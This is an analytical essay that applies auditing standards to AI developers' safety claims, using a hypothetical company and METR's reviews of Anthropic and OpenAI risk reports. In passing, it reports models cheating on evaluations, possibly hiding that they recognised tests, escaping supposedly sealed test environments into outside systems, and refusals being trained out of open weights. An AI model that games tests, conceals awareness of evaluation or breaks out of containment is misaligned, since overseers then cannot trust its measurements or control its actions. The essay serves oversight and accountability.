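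An auditor can give no assurance on the fit of the criterion, meaning whether a doubling of novices' success is the right place for the line and whether 1% of dangerous requests is a tolerable share to let through. This is because these are value judgments and no recognized body has written a standard for them. For now, developers mostly judge such questions themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the advice, with oversight from a board committee.

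Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define criteria themselves instead of only validating the company's. That would make it harder for a company to choose an easy test. But an auditor who calls Larkfield's line too generous is giving an expert opinion that other experts may reject, and should label it as opinion.

No auditor can give assurance on the outcome. After the six months, part of the outcome will be on record, such as whether Larkfield's monthly tests stayed within the limit, but it may never be known whether somebody got dangerous help without being noticed.

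| Part of the claim | Most it can bear now | Reason | At Larkfield | What would raise it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Reasonable assurance | Records, reruns and interviews can settle them | 150 volunteers assigned at random; 300 test attacks without a success | Already at the higher level; tamper-proof logs would make forgery harder |
| Faithful derivation from the assumptions | Reasonable assurance | The auditor can redo every step | R = 1.64 follows from the data; "below 2" does not | Already at the higher level, given full access to data and methods |
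| Support for the assumptions | Limited assurance for most; reasonable for narrow, well-documented ones | Past tests may not represent future users and attackers | Reasonable for "the internet-only group used no AI"; not even limited for elicitation, after a 25% miss | An unchanged model, a shorter period, an agreed standard for elicitation, and a run of predictions that outsiders have checked |
| Fit of the criterion | None | It is a value judgment with no outside standard | Whether 2 and 1% are the right limits | A standard from a recognized body that consulted openly; the auditor could then report whether Larkfield's limits meet it |
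| Outcome | None | It hasn't happened yet | Whether anyone gets dangerous help in the next six months | Nothing beforehand; afterwards the recorded part becomes a fact |

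## What outside reviewers have concluded so far

Outsiders have published reviews of several safety claims. The fullest come from METR, a nonprofit that now has staff working inside Anthropic. METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. METR didn't write its reviews under auditing standards, so it is a little unfair to judge them by those standards. But they are the closest thing to assurance reports on frontier AI that the public can read, and some are old enough to compare with later events.

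### Sabotage by Anthropic's models

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. The claim covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models within a stated scope. It lapses for any new model outside that scope.

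Two Anthropic researchers reviewed the claim internally, and METR reviewed it externally. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with the assessment, but acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

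Anthropic made a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) published two reviews of it, one of the text dated February 11 and one of a revised text from March 3, and promised another if the public version changed significantly. Readers can compare the two versions, which they usually can't do with financial accounts because auditors get errors corrected before publication.

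For that work, METR (2026) saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public text. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions and used its own tests of the model. METR mostly checked Anthropic's account of the evidence rather than the evidence itself.

### OpenAI's models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain such a model to remove its refusals, and that the company could not add safeguards later or take the model back. A claim that gpt-oss is below a threshold therefore has to hold for as long as somebody keeps a copy, while the same claim about a hosted model can lapse when the developer withdraws it.

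OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model itself, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and claimed that even this version stayed below its High level. METR (2025) reviewed the method and paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test of questions about laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on every one of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the result on that test could determine whether OpenAI treated a model as High.

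METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the rest. The count doesn't show whether the nine included the important ones. METR was advising OpenAI during the work, so if it had also given an opinion on the finished method, it would partly have been reviewing its own advice, which financial auditors try to avoid.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 came closer to an audit opinion. METR concluded that the model "indeed represents a low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to automated AI research and models escaping human control. It gave the main assumptions behind this positive conclusion by naming the changes in architecture, training and tools that would have undermined it. The underlying measurement was imprecise, with a 95% interval of 75 to 350 minutes for the model's time horizon.

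In June 2026 METR wrote that "we do not believe" GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. Despite the negative grammar, an auditor would call this a positive opinion, because METR stated what it believed about the model rather than only reporting that it had found no problem. That wording was quite strong for the evidence available. METR had set aside its own time-horizon results, which varied widely depending on how it scored cheating, and relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the general trend. An auditor with this evidence would have had good reason to say only that it had found no problem.

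According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR also found the cheating reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. That is decent evidence that OpenAI catches misbehaviour a model makes little effort to hide, but much weaker evidence that it catches misbehaviour a model conceals. Apollo Research, another safety group with early access, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them without saying so.

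OpenAI made separate claims about GPT-5.6's safeguards, which include new classifiers that check the model's output as it is generated and can stop an unsafe answer. METR's conclusion about automated research doesn't cover these claims.

### Automated research at Anthropic

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) published its review in May and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim.

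Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Surveys like this are unreliable even when the answers are counted correctly. In an earlier METR trial, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster (summarized in a progress report, METR 2025). METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without taking it over.

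METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any important field. The tests are fair evidence, because what a model fails to do in April is some indication of what it could do in February. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it.

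Under the American forecast standard, METR's findings would have required an adverse opinion, even though METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was right, because Anthropic's stated assumptions did not provide a reasonable basis for it. METR gave readers both judgments, which is more informative than an adverse opinion alone. Anthropic then prepared changes to its report, and METR published an updated review but advised people to read the original.

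#### Eleven weeks of access

Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, covered models up to July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An auditor giving limited assurance couldn't have written that nothing had come to their attention on the second point, so METR in effect gave a clean opinion on the risk level and a modified opinion on the threshold.

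The review drew on METR's much larger *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, and thezvi reproduces a summary of what METR saw: scores for internal models, figures on computing power and staffing, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The assessment seems to be the closest thing so far to a published report by an embedded evaluator, although METR began the work in August, before Anthropic announced its employee-like access in October.

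METR worded its three conclusions with different strengths. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It called AI the "likely" cause of most of the speed-up. On future progress, it wrote only that it "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" over the next 12 months. This last conclusion is in negative form, like a limited-assurance report. In a review of a company's accounts, finding nothing is good news for investors, but METR's finding is a warning, because without a bottleneck progress could get faster still.

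METR also disclosed that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An auditor would take this as a sign that another month's work could change it again.

Outsiders have since tested the estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models, and nearly always found a speed-up of about two. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If the analysis allows for that jump, the speed-up is only about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were only the unredacted part of METR's evidence and not the main reason for its conclusion.

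Readers can't settle that disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Financial auditors don't publish their evidence either, but readers trust their reports partly because auditors need a licence and follow published standards, and regulators can inspect their files. METR has a good reputation but none of these safeguards, so its readers depend more on seeing the evidence.

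### Who could change the text

The companies' control over what METR published has varied a good deal. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In October 2026, Anthropic could still veto or redact METR's review of the misalignment part of its August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

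In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR had the most freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several companies and gave none of them the right to approve it. METR still warned that the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

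Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, who may leave out a harsh sentence to avoid a fight. Readers can't measure that effect, but they can allow for it if they are told who had which rights. Money raises a similar concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation. It also reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

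### The reviews as assurance reports

| Review | Claim | Access and work | Form of conclusion | Main assumption or caveat | Period covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR on sabotage, October 2025 | Risk is very low but not negligible | Drafts with and without redactions, other material | Positive: METR agrees | Anthropic answered in good faith | Models of summer 2025, and later ones within a stated scope |
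| METR on gpt-oss, October 2025 | Even a retrained version stays below High | Test methods, then the published paper | Recommendations | OpenAI chose which to adopt | Open-ended, since nobody can recall the copies |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The model is a low-risk step from GPT-5 | METR's own tests, and confidential information from OpenAI | Positive | No critical change in architecture, training incentives or tools | This model |
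| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Risk is very low | Anthropic's report, non-public material, METR's own tests | Positive on the risk, adverse on Anthropic's support for it | The staff survey is weak evidence | Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model would not fully automate AI research | METR's own tests, OpenAI's scores | Positive: "we do not believe" it would | METR's main measurement was not robust | This model |
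| METR on automated research, November 2026 | Risk is low and the threshold not met | 11 weeks with internal data, about 15 interviews | Positive on the risk, doubtful on the threshold | Readers can't see most of the key evidence | Models up to July 15, 2026 |

The biggest gap is that METR doesn't attach a level of assurance to its conclusions. It wrote that it agreed with Anthropic in 2025, after reading drafts and asking questions, and used the same word in November 2026, after 11 weeks with internal data. Readers have to work out how much more assurance the second review provides.

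An auditor's report on a forecast would also refer readers to a full list of the material assumptions, with the hypothetical ones marked, and state separately whether the conclusion follows from them. METR mentions assumptions where they affect its argument, but readers can't tell whether any are missing. Its GPT-5 review came closer to a full list, because OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about matters METR couldn't test from outside. The criterion for judging a forecast is often missing too, since neither Anthropic nor METR gives a range for "low" or "very low".

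Few of the conclusions have an end date. METR's November review covers models up to July 15 and came out 113 days later. In that time, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training two newer internal models, which METR calls Model 3 and Model 4. The review was accurate for the period it covered, but Anthropic's researchers had moved on to stronger models by the time it came out.

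METR's reports are better than an auditor's clean opinion on a company's forecast in one respect. They include the reviewer's criticisms of the evidence, while a clean opinion leaves out nearly all of the auditor's doubts.

### How earlier claims held up

When a claim turns out to be wrong, a fair test is whether an auditor could have found the weakness using records that existed at the time and a check they would have had reason to make. In hindsight, it is easy to decide that any competent auditor would have caught it.

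#### Sealed test environments

Developers test how well their models can attack computer systems in environments meant to be cut off from the outside world. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of such tests and into other organizations' systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30. It found the fourth, which dated from January, while compiling transcripts for METR in August.

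An auditor could have caught this error. "The test has no internet access" is a claim about the present, and someone can check it in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. An auditor would also have had a reason to check, because the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and much of the protection depended on the isolation.

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have been enough to find the three incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, and if each incident took up one, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of reading any of the three. The search also missed a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access.

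Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An auditor would want to know how well the filter finds previously unknown incidents, and might test it by planting invented ones. They would also notice that Anthropic relied on Claude to review Claude's behaviour.

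The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose sabotage risk METR reviewed in March. METR couldn't have known about the incident because Anthropic didn't yet know about it. Knowing might not have changed METR's view, since Claude had been told that nothing around it was real, but any reviewer of sabotage risk would have wanted to see the incident. A company's answers to two dozen questions can only include what the company knows, and Anthropic found this incident because it had to hand over raw transcripts.

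The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a harder case, because the agents broke through the barrier themselves, whereas at Anthropic somebody had left a connection open. An auditor could have recorded the assumption that no model under test could do this, and asked whether anyone had tried to break out using a model of the same strength. If nobody had, the auditor could have refused to give assurance on the isolation, but might still have missed the particular weakness.

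#### Just under a factor of two

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic stated that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", below its threshold of a doubling. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private data, which is 1.5% below the threshold and makes Anthropic's statement true.

Checking how far a figure is from a threshold is routine, and here it would have shown that the data were inconclusive. METR's estimate for October had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With similar uncertainty around an estimate of 1.97, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. An auditor in August could therefore have reported that Anthropic hadn't shown it was below the threshold, but not that it was above it. Ord's objection is still unresolved, and when Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it relied on what it expected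 from future models as well as on its current rate of progress.

METR could do the check, which needed access to private figures, because Anthropic invited it in. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

METR has been careful about how far its finding goes, but Ajeya Cotra, a member of its staff, went further. thezvi quotes her view, based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

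#### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low" in July. In its August Risk Report, it raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", and in September it also rated Opus 5.5 "low".

This should not count as a failed prediction. No catastrophe has shown that the July rating was mistaken, and in August Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A company is right to raise its estimate as its models get stronger, and an auditor who penalized every upward revision would discourage developers from making any.

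An auditor in July could still have found a less dramatic weakness in the claim by asking Anthropic what evidence would move the rating from "very low" to "low". If staff had no answer, or gave different ones, the rating had no usable criterion and the auditor could not have given any assurance on it. The auditor would also have asked whether the rating depended on test environments being sealed, because Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents that month.

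#### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, in its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its first model at that level.

The August statement was almost certain to hold up, so it is more useful to examine OpenAI's earlier assumption that the unfinished Astra model was below the Critical level. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, so some work had presumably been going on under weaker ones. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so continuing that work in effect assumed the model was not yet Critical.

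An auditor could have tested that assumption in June by asking how often OpenAI ran its cyber tests during training and how much the scores rose between rounds. If a typical rise was larger than the remaining distance to the threshold, Astra could have crossed it unnoticed between two rounds. The auditor could then have recommended more frequent tests, or Critical-level protection from the start, without predicting how Astra would turn out. Whether an auditor would have found this problem depends on the dates and scores in OpenAI's files. An auditor looking back now should ask for those, and for the date of the first result that made anyone at the company doubt that Astra was below the threshold.

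## Writing the opinion

METR has no fixed form for its reviews, but Larkfield's auditor can borrow one from the reports that accountants write on forecasts. The auditor first needs a claim that the evidence can support. Larkfield's original claim, that R is below 2 and will stay there for six months, would fail. After hearing this, its managers write a more modest statement:

> In our trial, novices with our model completed the task 1.64 times as often as novices with only the internet. The 95% interval runs from 0.83 to 3.2, so the trial does not show whether the true ratio is below the threshold of 2 in our safety framework. We assume that before February 28, 2027, users will raise the ratio at most 25% above our estimate, to about 2.05.

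The 25% is the larger of the company's two past misses. The statement stops at the end of February because Larkfield plans to give the model a better search tool in March.

A company that rewrites its claim after seeing the auditor's findings could be trying to escape them. The AUASB's 2012 standard on fundraising documents covers something similar. Under it, an auditor may not agree to change the terms of a job without a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence gathered before the change. Applied to Larkfield, this rule lets managers claim less, but the second version must still show the findings that undermined the first. If they had just deleted every mention of the line, the auditor should have refused the change.

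### A report the auditor could sign

The auditor's report on the new statement begins by identifying it.

> We have examined Larkfield's statement of December 7, 2026, about how much version 4 of its model helps novices with the biology task in its safety framework. We did not examine the company's safeguards.

A customer who buys version 5 next year can see that this report is about a different product. The auditor mentions the safeguards because readers may otherwise assume that an "independent auditor's report" on AI safety covers them.

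> Larkfield's managers are responsible for the statement and for every assumption in it. We are responsible for our conclusions about it.

The PCAOB reasons that a forecast depends on the company's own plans and actions, so only the company can take responsibility for its assumptions. Larkfield's managers, for example, decide when the new tool comes out. The auditor may help a company identify its assumptions, as Larkfield's auditor did, but may not describe that help in the report as preparing the forecast. If the auditor had chosen the 25%, they would now be examining their own assumption.

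> We judged the statement against version 2 of Larkfield's reporting criteria, which appear beside it. We give no opinion on whether the company has set the right threshold.

To make an honest statement under these criteria, Larkfield must give its estimate and interval, disclose every significant assumption, and explain how the result compares with the line. The auditor can apply the criteria without deciding how much help to novices is too much.

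> We checked all 150 volunteers' results against the laboratory records, repeated the calculations, read 30 volunteers' chat logs, and compared Larkfield's two earlier predictions with later measurements by outsiders. We did not repeat the trial with better-trained volunteers.

The last sentence probably gives an expert reader more information than the list before it, because poor elicitation is the most likely source of error in the estimate.

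> In our opinion, Larkfield has calculated its estimate and interval correctly from the trial results and presented them as the criteria require. This opinion gives reasonable assurance, a much higher level than we can give on the assumptions.

This opinion is positive because the auditor can redo every step. The comparison between the two levels is there because people often miss the difference when only one conclusion mentions it.

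> Nobody has measured how much help determined novices can get from this model, so we can give only limited assurance on Larkfield's assumptions. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that these assumptions do not provide a reasonable basis for the statement.

Auditors who give limited assurance usually explain that they did much less work than a full examination requires. Here the auditor explains that the evidence has a gap, which a better trial could fill. The auditor can sign this opinion now, though they couldn't sign one on Larkfield's first claim, because the company has allowed for an error as large as its last one. It is a close call, since the errors grew from 15% to 25% and the next could be larger. But both earlier predictions covered six months and this one covers about two, so a 25% margin is not obviously too small.

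> The trial does not show that the ratio is below 2, and we do not conclude that it is. Actual results will probably differ from Larkfield's estimate, and the difference may be important.

The auditor of a financial forecast includes a warning like the second sentence, but a year later everyone can see what the company earned. Here, nobody will learn the true ratio unless someone measures it again, so the auditor should ask Larkfield to have outsiders measure it before March and to publish the result.

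> We completed our work on December 18, 2026. This report lapses on February 28, 2027, or earlier if Larkfield gives the model a new tool, trains it further or changes the threshold in its safety framework, or if an outside measurement of the ratio is more than 25% above Larkfield's estimate. Larkfield has agreed to announce any of these events beside this report within two working days.

Larkfield gets a clean report, but its own statement gives a ratio of 2.05 if users gain as much as it assumes they might, and its framework requires stronger safeguards at 2. Anyone who reads the two documents together will ask why the stronger safeguards aren't already running.

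### Dates and triggers

Under PCAOB rules, an accountant dates the report on the day they finish their procedures, and the standard report includes a disclaimer of any duty to update it. This is tolerable for a revenue forecast because a bondholder can follow news about the company and its industry. But outsiders can't see when a developer retrains its model, so an AI report needs terms that make it expire automatically.

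The report stops applying if the model gets a new tool, because the volunteers worked without it, or after further training, because the trial tested a different model. It also stops applying if the threshold changes, even if the model is only as capable as before, because the statement compares the model with the old threshold. The trigger for outside measurements covers changes that Larkfield doesn't control, such as software that users build around the model.

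Developers adjust their models so often that a strict reading of "trains it further" could make the report lapse within days. Changing this to "significant further training" would bring back the vagueness that the auditor removed from the claim. Larkfield could instead run the same 500 biology questions after every update and treat the report as lapsed if the score rises by more than three percentage points. This test would miss some changes, but the company couldn't argue afterwards about whether the report had lapsed.

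A trigger is only useful if someone will notice the event and tell readers. Larkfield knows when it releases a tool, but if it might not tell readers, the auditor can reserve the right to announce the lapse. Copies of the report will keep circulating after it lapses, so the first page should give the end date.

A lapsed report means that nobody has examined the current version of the model, and isn't evidence that the model has become dangerous. Reports with shorter periods lapse more often, and a developer that updates its model monthly could spend much of its time and money on renewals. But the AUASB has auditors turn down work on a forecast whose period is unacceptable, and notes that a company is less likely to have reasonable grounds for a forecast the further ahead it looks.

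### One trial and four claims

The trial results are the same whatever Larkfield writes about them, but the opinion changes with the wording.

| What Larkfield claims | What the auditor can sign |
| --- | --- |
| "The model is below the threshold" | An adverse opinion, because the claim lacks a reasonable basis |
| "The model is below the threshold for people like our volunteers" | An adverse opinion, because the interval still reaches 3.2 |
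| "Our best estimate is 1.64, the range includes values above 2, and we assume a gain of at most 25%" | A positive opinion on the calculation and presentation, and limited assurance on the assumptions |
| "In our trial, 18 of 75 people with the model and 11 of 75 without it completed the task" | A positive opinion, with no assumptions about anyone outside the trial |

The last claim is the safest to sign but the least useful, because nobody makes a decision based on what 150 particular people did. The claim above it is more useful to a customer or regulator because it includes an estimate, its uncertainty, and an assumption they can disagree with.

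Larkfield might hope to win back the simple claim by running a bigger trial. A bigger trial would narrow the interval, but the company also has to allow for a gain of 25%, which means that R has to start below

2 / 1.25 = 1.6.

The current estimate is 1.64. If it stayed there, Larkfield could not show that the model is below the threshold even with ten thousand volunteers.

Larkfield could support the simple claim for a weaker model. Suppose R came out at 1.2, with the same success rate of 14.7% for people using only the internet. The top of the 95% interval would have to be no higher than 1.6, which would require about 490 people in each group. If Larkfield also had good evidence for the 25%, the auditor could sign a much plainer report.

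A developer could abuse this freedom by searching for wording that gets a clean opinion and then advertising only that the opinion was clean. The AUASB's standard has the auditor and the company agree in advance on the type of conclusion and its proposed wording, which leaves less room for bargaining after the results are known. The auditor should also insist that Larkfield publish the statement and the report together, so that the opinion never appears without the claim it refers to.

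### Adverse opinions and disclaimers

If Larkfield had refused to change its first claim, the auditor would have replaced the conclusions with something like this.

> Larkfield claims that the ratio is below 2 and will stay there until June 30, 2027. Its trial gave an estimate of 1.64, with a 95% interval of 0.83 to 3.2. The company assumes that users will get no more from the model than its volunteers did, although outsiders measured ratios 15% and 25% above its last two predictions. It also plans to give the model a better search tool in March. For these reasons, in our opinion, Larkfield does not have a reasonable basis for its claim. We have not concluded that the ratio is 2 or higher.

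The PCAOB tells auditors to give all the substantive reasons for an adverse opinion in a separate paragraph. This is especially useful here because readers can check each reason and Larkfield can see what it would have to fix.

The final sentence prevents a misreading. An adverse opinion on a company's accounts means that the accounts are wrong, but this one means that Larkfield can't back up its claim, which might still be true. A newspaper could easily report it as "auditor finds AI model dangerous", and Larkfield could fairly complain if the auditor hadn't ruled out that reading.

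The auditor gives a disclaimer when they can't get the evidence to judge either way, for example if nobody at Larkfield can establish whether the model's refusals were on during the trial.

> Larkfield's statement assumes that it had switched off the model's refusals for the trial. Larkfield kept no record of the setting, and the staff we interviewed disagreed about it. If the refusals were on, the trial understates how much the model can help, by an amount we cannot estimate. Our work was therefore not sufficient for us to form an opinion on Larkfield's estimate or its assumptions, and we do not express one.

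A disclaimer sounds milder than an adverse opinion, so a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to lose or withhold records. The auditor can discourage this by stating in the report whose decision or mistake left the evidence missing. The PCAOB also requires auditors who disclaim to describe any serious faults they found in the presentation. If Larkfield had left the interval out of its statement, an auditor who disclaimed would still have to mention the omission.

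#### Why "except for" doesn't fit

Larkfield's managers might ask for a compromise: "In our opinion, the ratio is below 2, except for the effects of the assumption that volunteers got as much from the model as other users will." In an audit of past accounts, an opinion with an exception still covers most of the accounts.

A claim about a threshold is either true or false. A gain of 22% from better elicitation would raise R from 1.64 to the threshold of 2, so an exception for elicitation would cover an error that could reverse the answer. An opinion with that exception would not tell readers whether the model is below the threshold.

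As with a forecast, the auditor can still give an "except for" opinion when the fault is in the presentation. If Larkfield forgot to disclose how it recruited its volunteers, the auditor could say so and approve the rest.

### Claims that depend on an "if"

Larkfield also wants to publish the claim that its safeguards will let at most 1% of attempts to get dangerous help succeed over the next year, "assuming the weights are not stolen". A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work. Someone who stole them could run the model on their own computers, without Larkfield's filters or monitoring, and could retrain it to stop refusing.

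The auditor would first ask whether Larkfield expects the weights to stay safe. If it does, and can show that outside experts have tried hard to steal them and failed, the assumption is a best estimate that the auditor can test like any other. If the company has assumed there will be no theft only to simplify the claim, the assumption is hypothetical. The auditor then doesn't need evidence for it, and readers get a claim whose largest risk nobody has examined.

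The arithmetic shows how much an "if" can hide. Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts during the year, and that all of them would succeed with stolen weights. Without a theft, a 1% success rate allows 10 successes. If the chance of theft is 5%, the expected number is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5,

which is about six times as many. Even with a 1% chance of theft the figure would be about 20, double the number that the published claim implies. Every word of the claim could be true, and a member of the public who took 1% as the risk would still be badly wrong.

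Some readers can use such a claim safely, as a bank can use a projection, because they can question the company. An insurer could ask for the security test results, decide for itself how likely a theft is, and raise the premium or exclude theft from the policy. A government agency with the power to demand documents could also get the results and judge the risk itself. The auditor would name these readers in the report and restrict its use to them.

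Larkfield could publish the conditional claim if it came with an unconditional one, like a projection that supplements a forecast. That would mean publishing the 59.5 as well as the 10, along with the estimated chance of theft. Many developers would hesitate to publish the chance of theft. If Larkfield hesitates, it should keep the conditional claim out of its public documents.

A private report can still leak, or the company can use it in a sales presentation to claim it was "independently audited". The AUASB's standard has the auditor disclaim responsibility to anyone outside the intended readership, but this protects the auditor more than a customer who never sees the disclaimer. The standard's rule that auditors should not take the job if the company means to use their name inappropriately is better protection, because it applies before the audit begins.

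Theft of the weights would work poorly as a trigger that makes the report lapse. Larkfield can announce a new tool on the day it comes out, but it might not discover a theft for months, if at all. The report would look valid during the period when readers most needed to know that it had lapsed.

### What readers take from these reports

This careful wording only helps if readers can tell one kind of conclusion from another. Accounting researchers have tested for decades whether investors, shareholders and students can do so, but none of the experiments described here used a report about AI.

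The closest study is about financial forecasts. *Assurance provided by auditors' reports on prospective financial information* (Schelluch and Gay, 2006) studied Australian auditors, shareholders, and the company secretaries and accountants who prepare such figures. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020), a review of research on what people expect from audits, reports that participants gave their beliefs on 47 scales, each running between two opposite phrases. They could tell a positive opinion from a negative one, but the shareholders' answers suggested that negative assurance on the assumptions might confuse people and might not give the market what it wants. Larkfield's report contains a negative assurance conclusion of this kind.

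Schelluch and Gay also found that auditors considered forecasts more reliable than the other two groups did, whereas most studies of audits find that the public expects too much of them. Ordinary readers may already be wary of predictions. Roebuck, Simnett and Ho (2000), in *Understanding assurance services reports*, gave shareholders reports on either past or prospective information, in which the auditor described either more or less work. Shareholders took more assurance from the reports on past information, but describing more work made no difference to them.

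That second result suggests that readers often won't work out the level of assurance from a list of procedures. An explicit comparison works better. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* (Low and Boo, 2012) tested sentences that compare the evidence and assurance in one type of report with those in the other. The study varied the type of report and whether it included such sentences, and divided participants into two groups by their knowledge of assurance. Without the sentences, participants couldn't distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. When only the limited-assurance report had them, as the rules then required, only the better-informed participants could. When both reports had them, both groups saw the difference more clearly. This is a good reason for Larkfield's auditor to mention the other level in each conclusion.

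Even readers who notice the difference between limited and reasonable assurance may underestimate it. In the working paper *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) asked 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, standing in for small investors, to read an invented electronics company's report on its water use. Each person also saw an auditor's report giving either limited or reasonable assurance, then rated their confidence in the information from 1 to 11.

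| Average confidence (1 to 11) | Auditors | MBA students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable assurance | 7.52 | 7.38 |
| Limited assurance | 5.80 | 6.49 |
| Drop | 1.72 | 0.89 |

The students lowered their confidence about half as much as the auditors did when assurance was limited rather than reasonable. The two groups roughly agreed under reasonable assurance, but under limited assurance the students were more confident by 0.69 points, a modest gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was significantly larger under limited assurance, but only just, and only in a one-sided test, which relies on Bhaskar and colleagues having predicted the direction. They use the auditors' answers as a benchmark without assuming they are correct.

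Real readers would probably do worse than these students. Participants had to answer questions about the auditor's report correctly before they could go on, and few customers reading a safety claim will be tested on it. The water report was also easier material, because it mostly described what the company had already done.

Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, gave 436 American small investors a sustainability report with either limited or reasonable assurance, presented in a separate report or combined with the financial audit. In the combined format, the level of assurance made no difference to people's judgments. With a separate report, people found the information more credible and were more willing to invest when the assurance was limited, the reverse of what standard-setters intend. *The Influence of Sustainability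 Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* (Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues, 2017) reported that participants thought a limited-assurance report conveyed more assurance than a reasonable-assurance one. The two papers may describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

It isn't clear why this happened. "Limited" and "reasonable" are poor labels for anyone who hasn't learned what they mean in auditing, since a reasonable amount doesn't sound like a lot. Larkfield's auditor could follow each label with a plain explanation, and should be a little wary of putting two levels in one report, since readers ignored the level altogether in the combined format.

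### Two objections

An impatient reader could object that the caveats in Larkfield's report leave nothing of substance. The auditor won't state that the model is below the line, gives no opinion on the line itself, warns that the estimate will probably be wrong, and has the opinion expire in ten weeks.

Despite the objection, the opinion does rule things out. The auditor would have refused to sign if Larkfield had miscounted its successes, left out the interval, or allowed for a gain of only 5% after missing by 25%. The opinion also commits Larkfield to a public estimate that may pass the line, which the company would surely have preferred to avoid.

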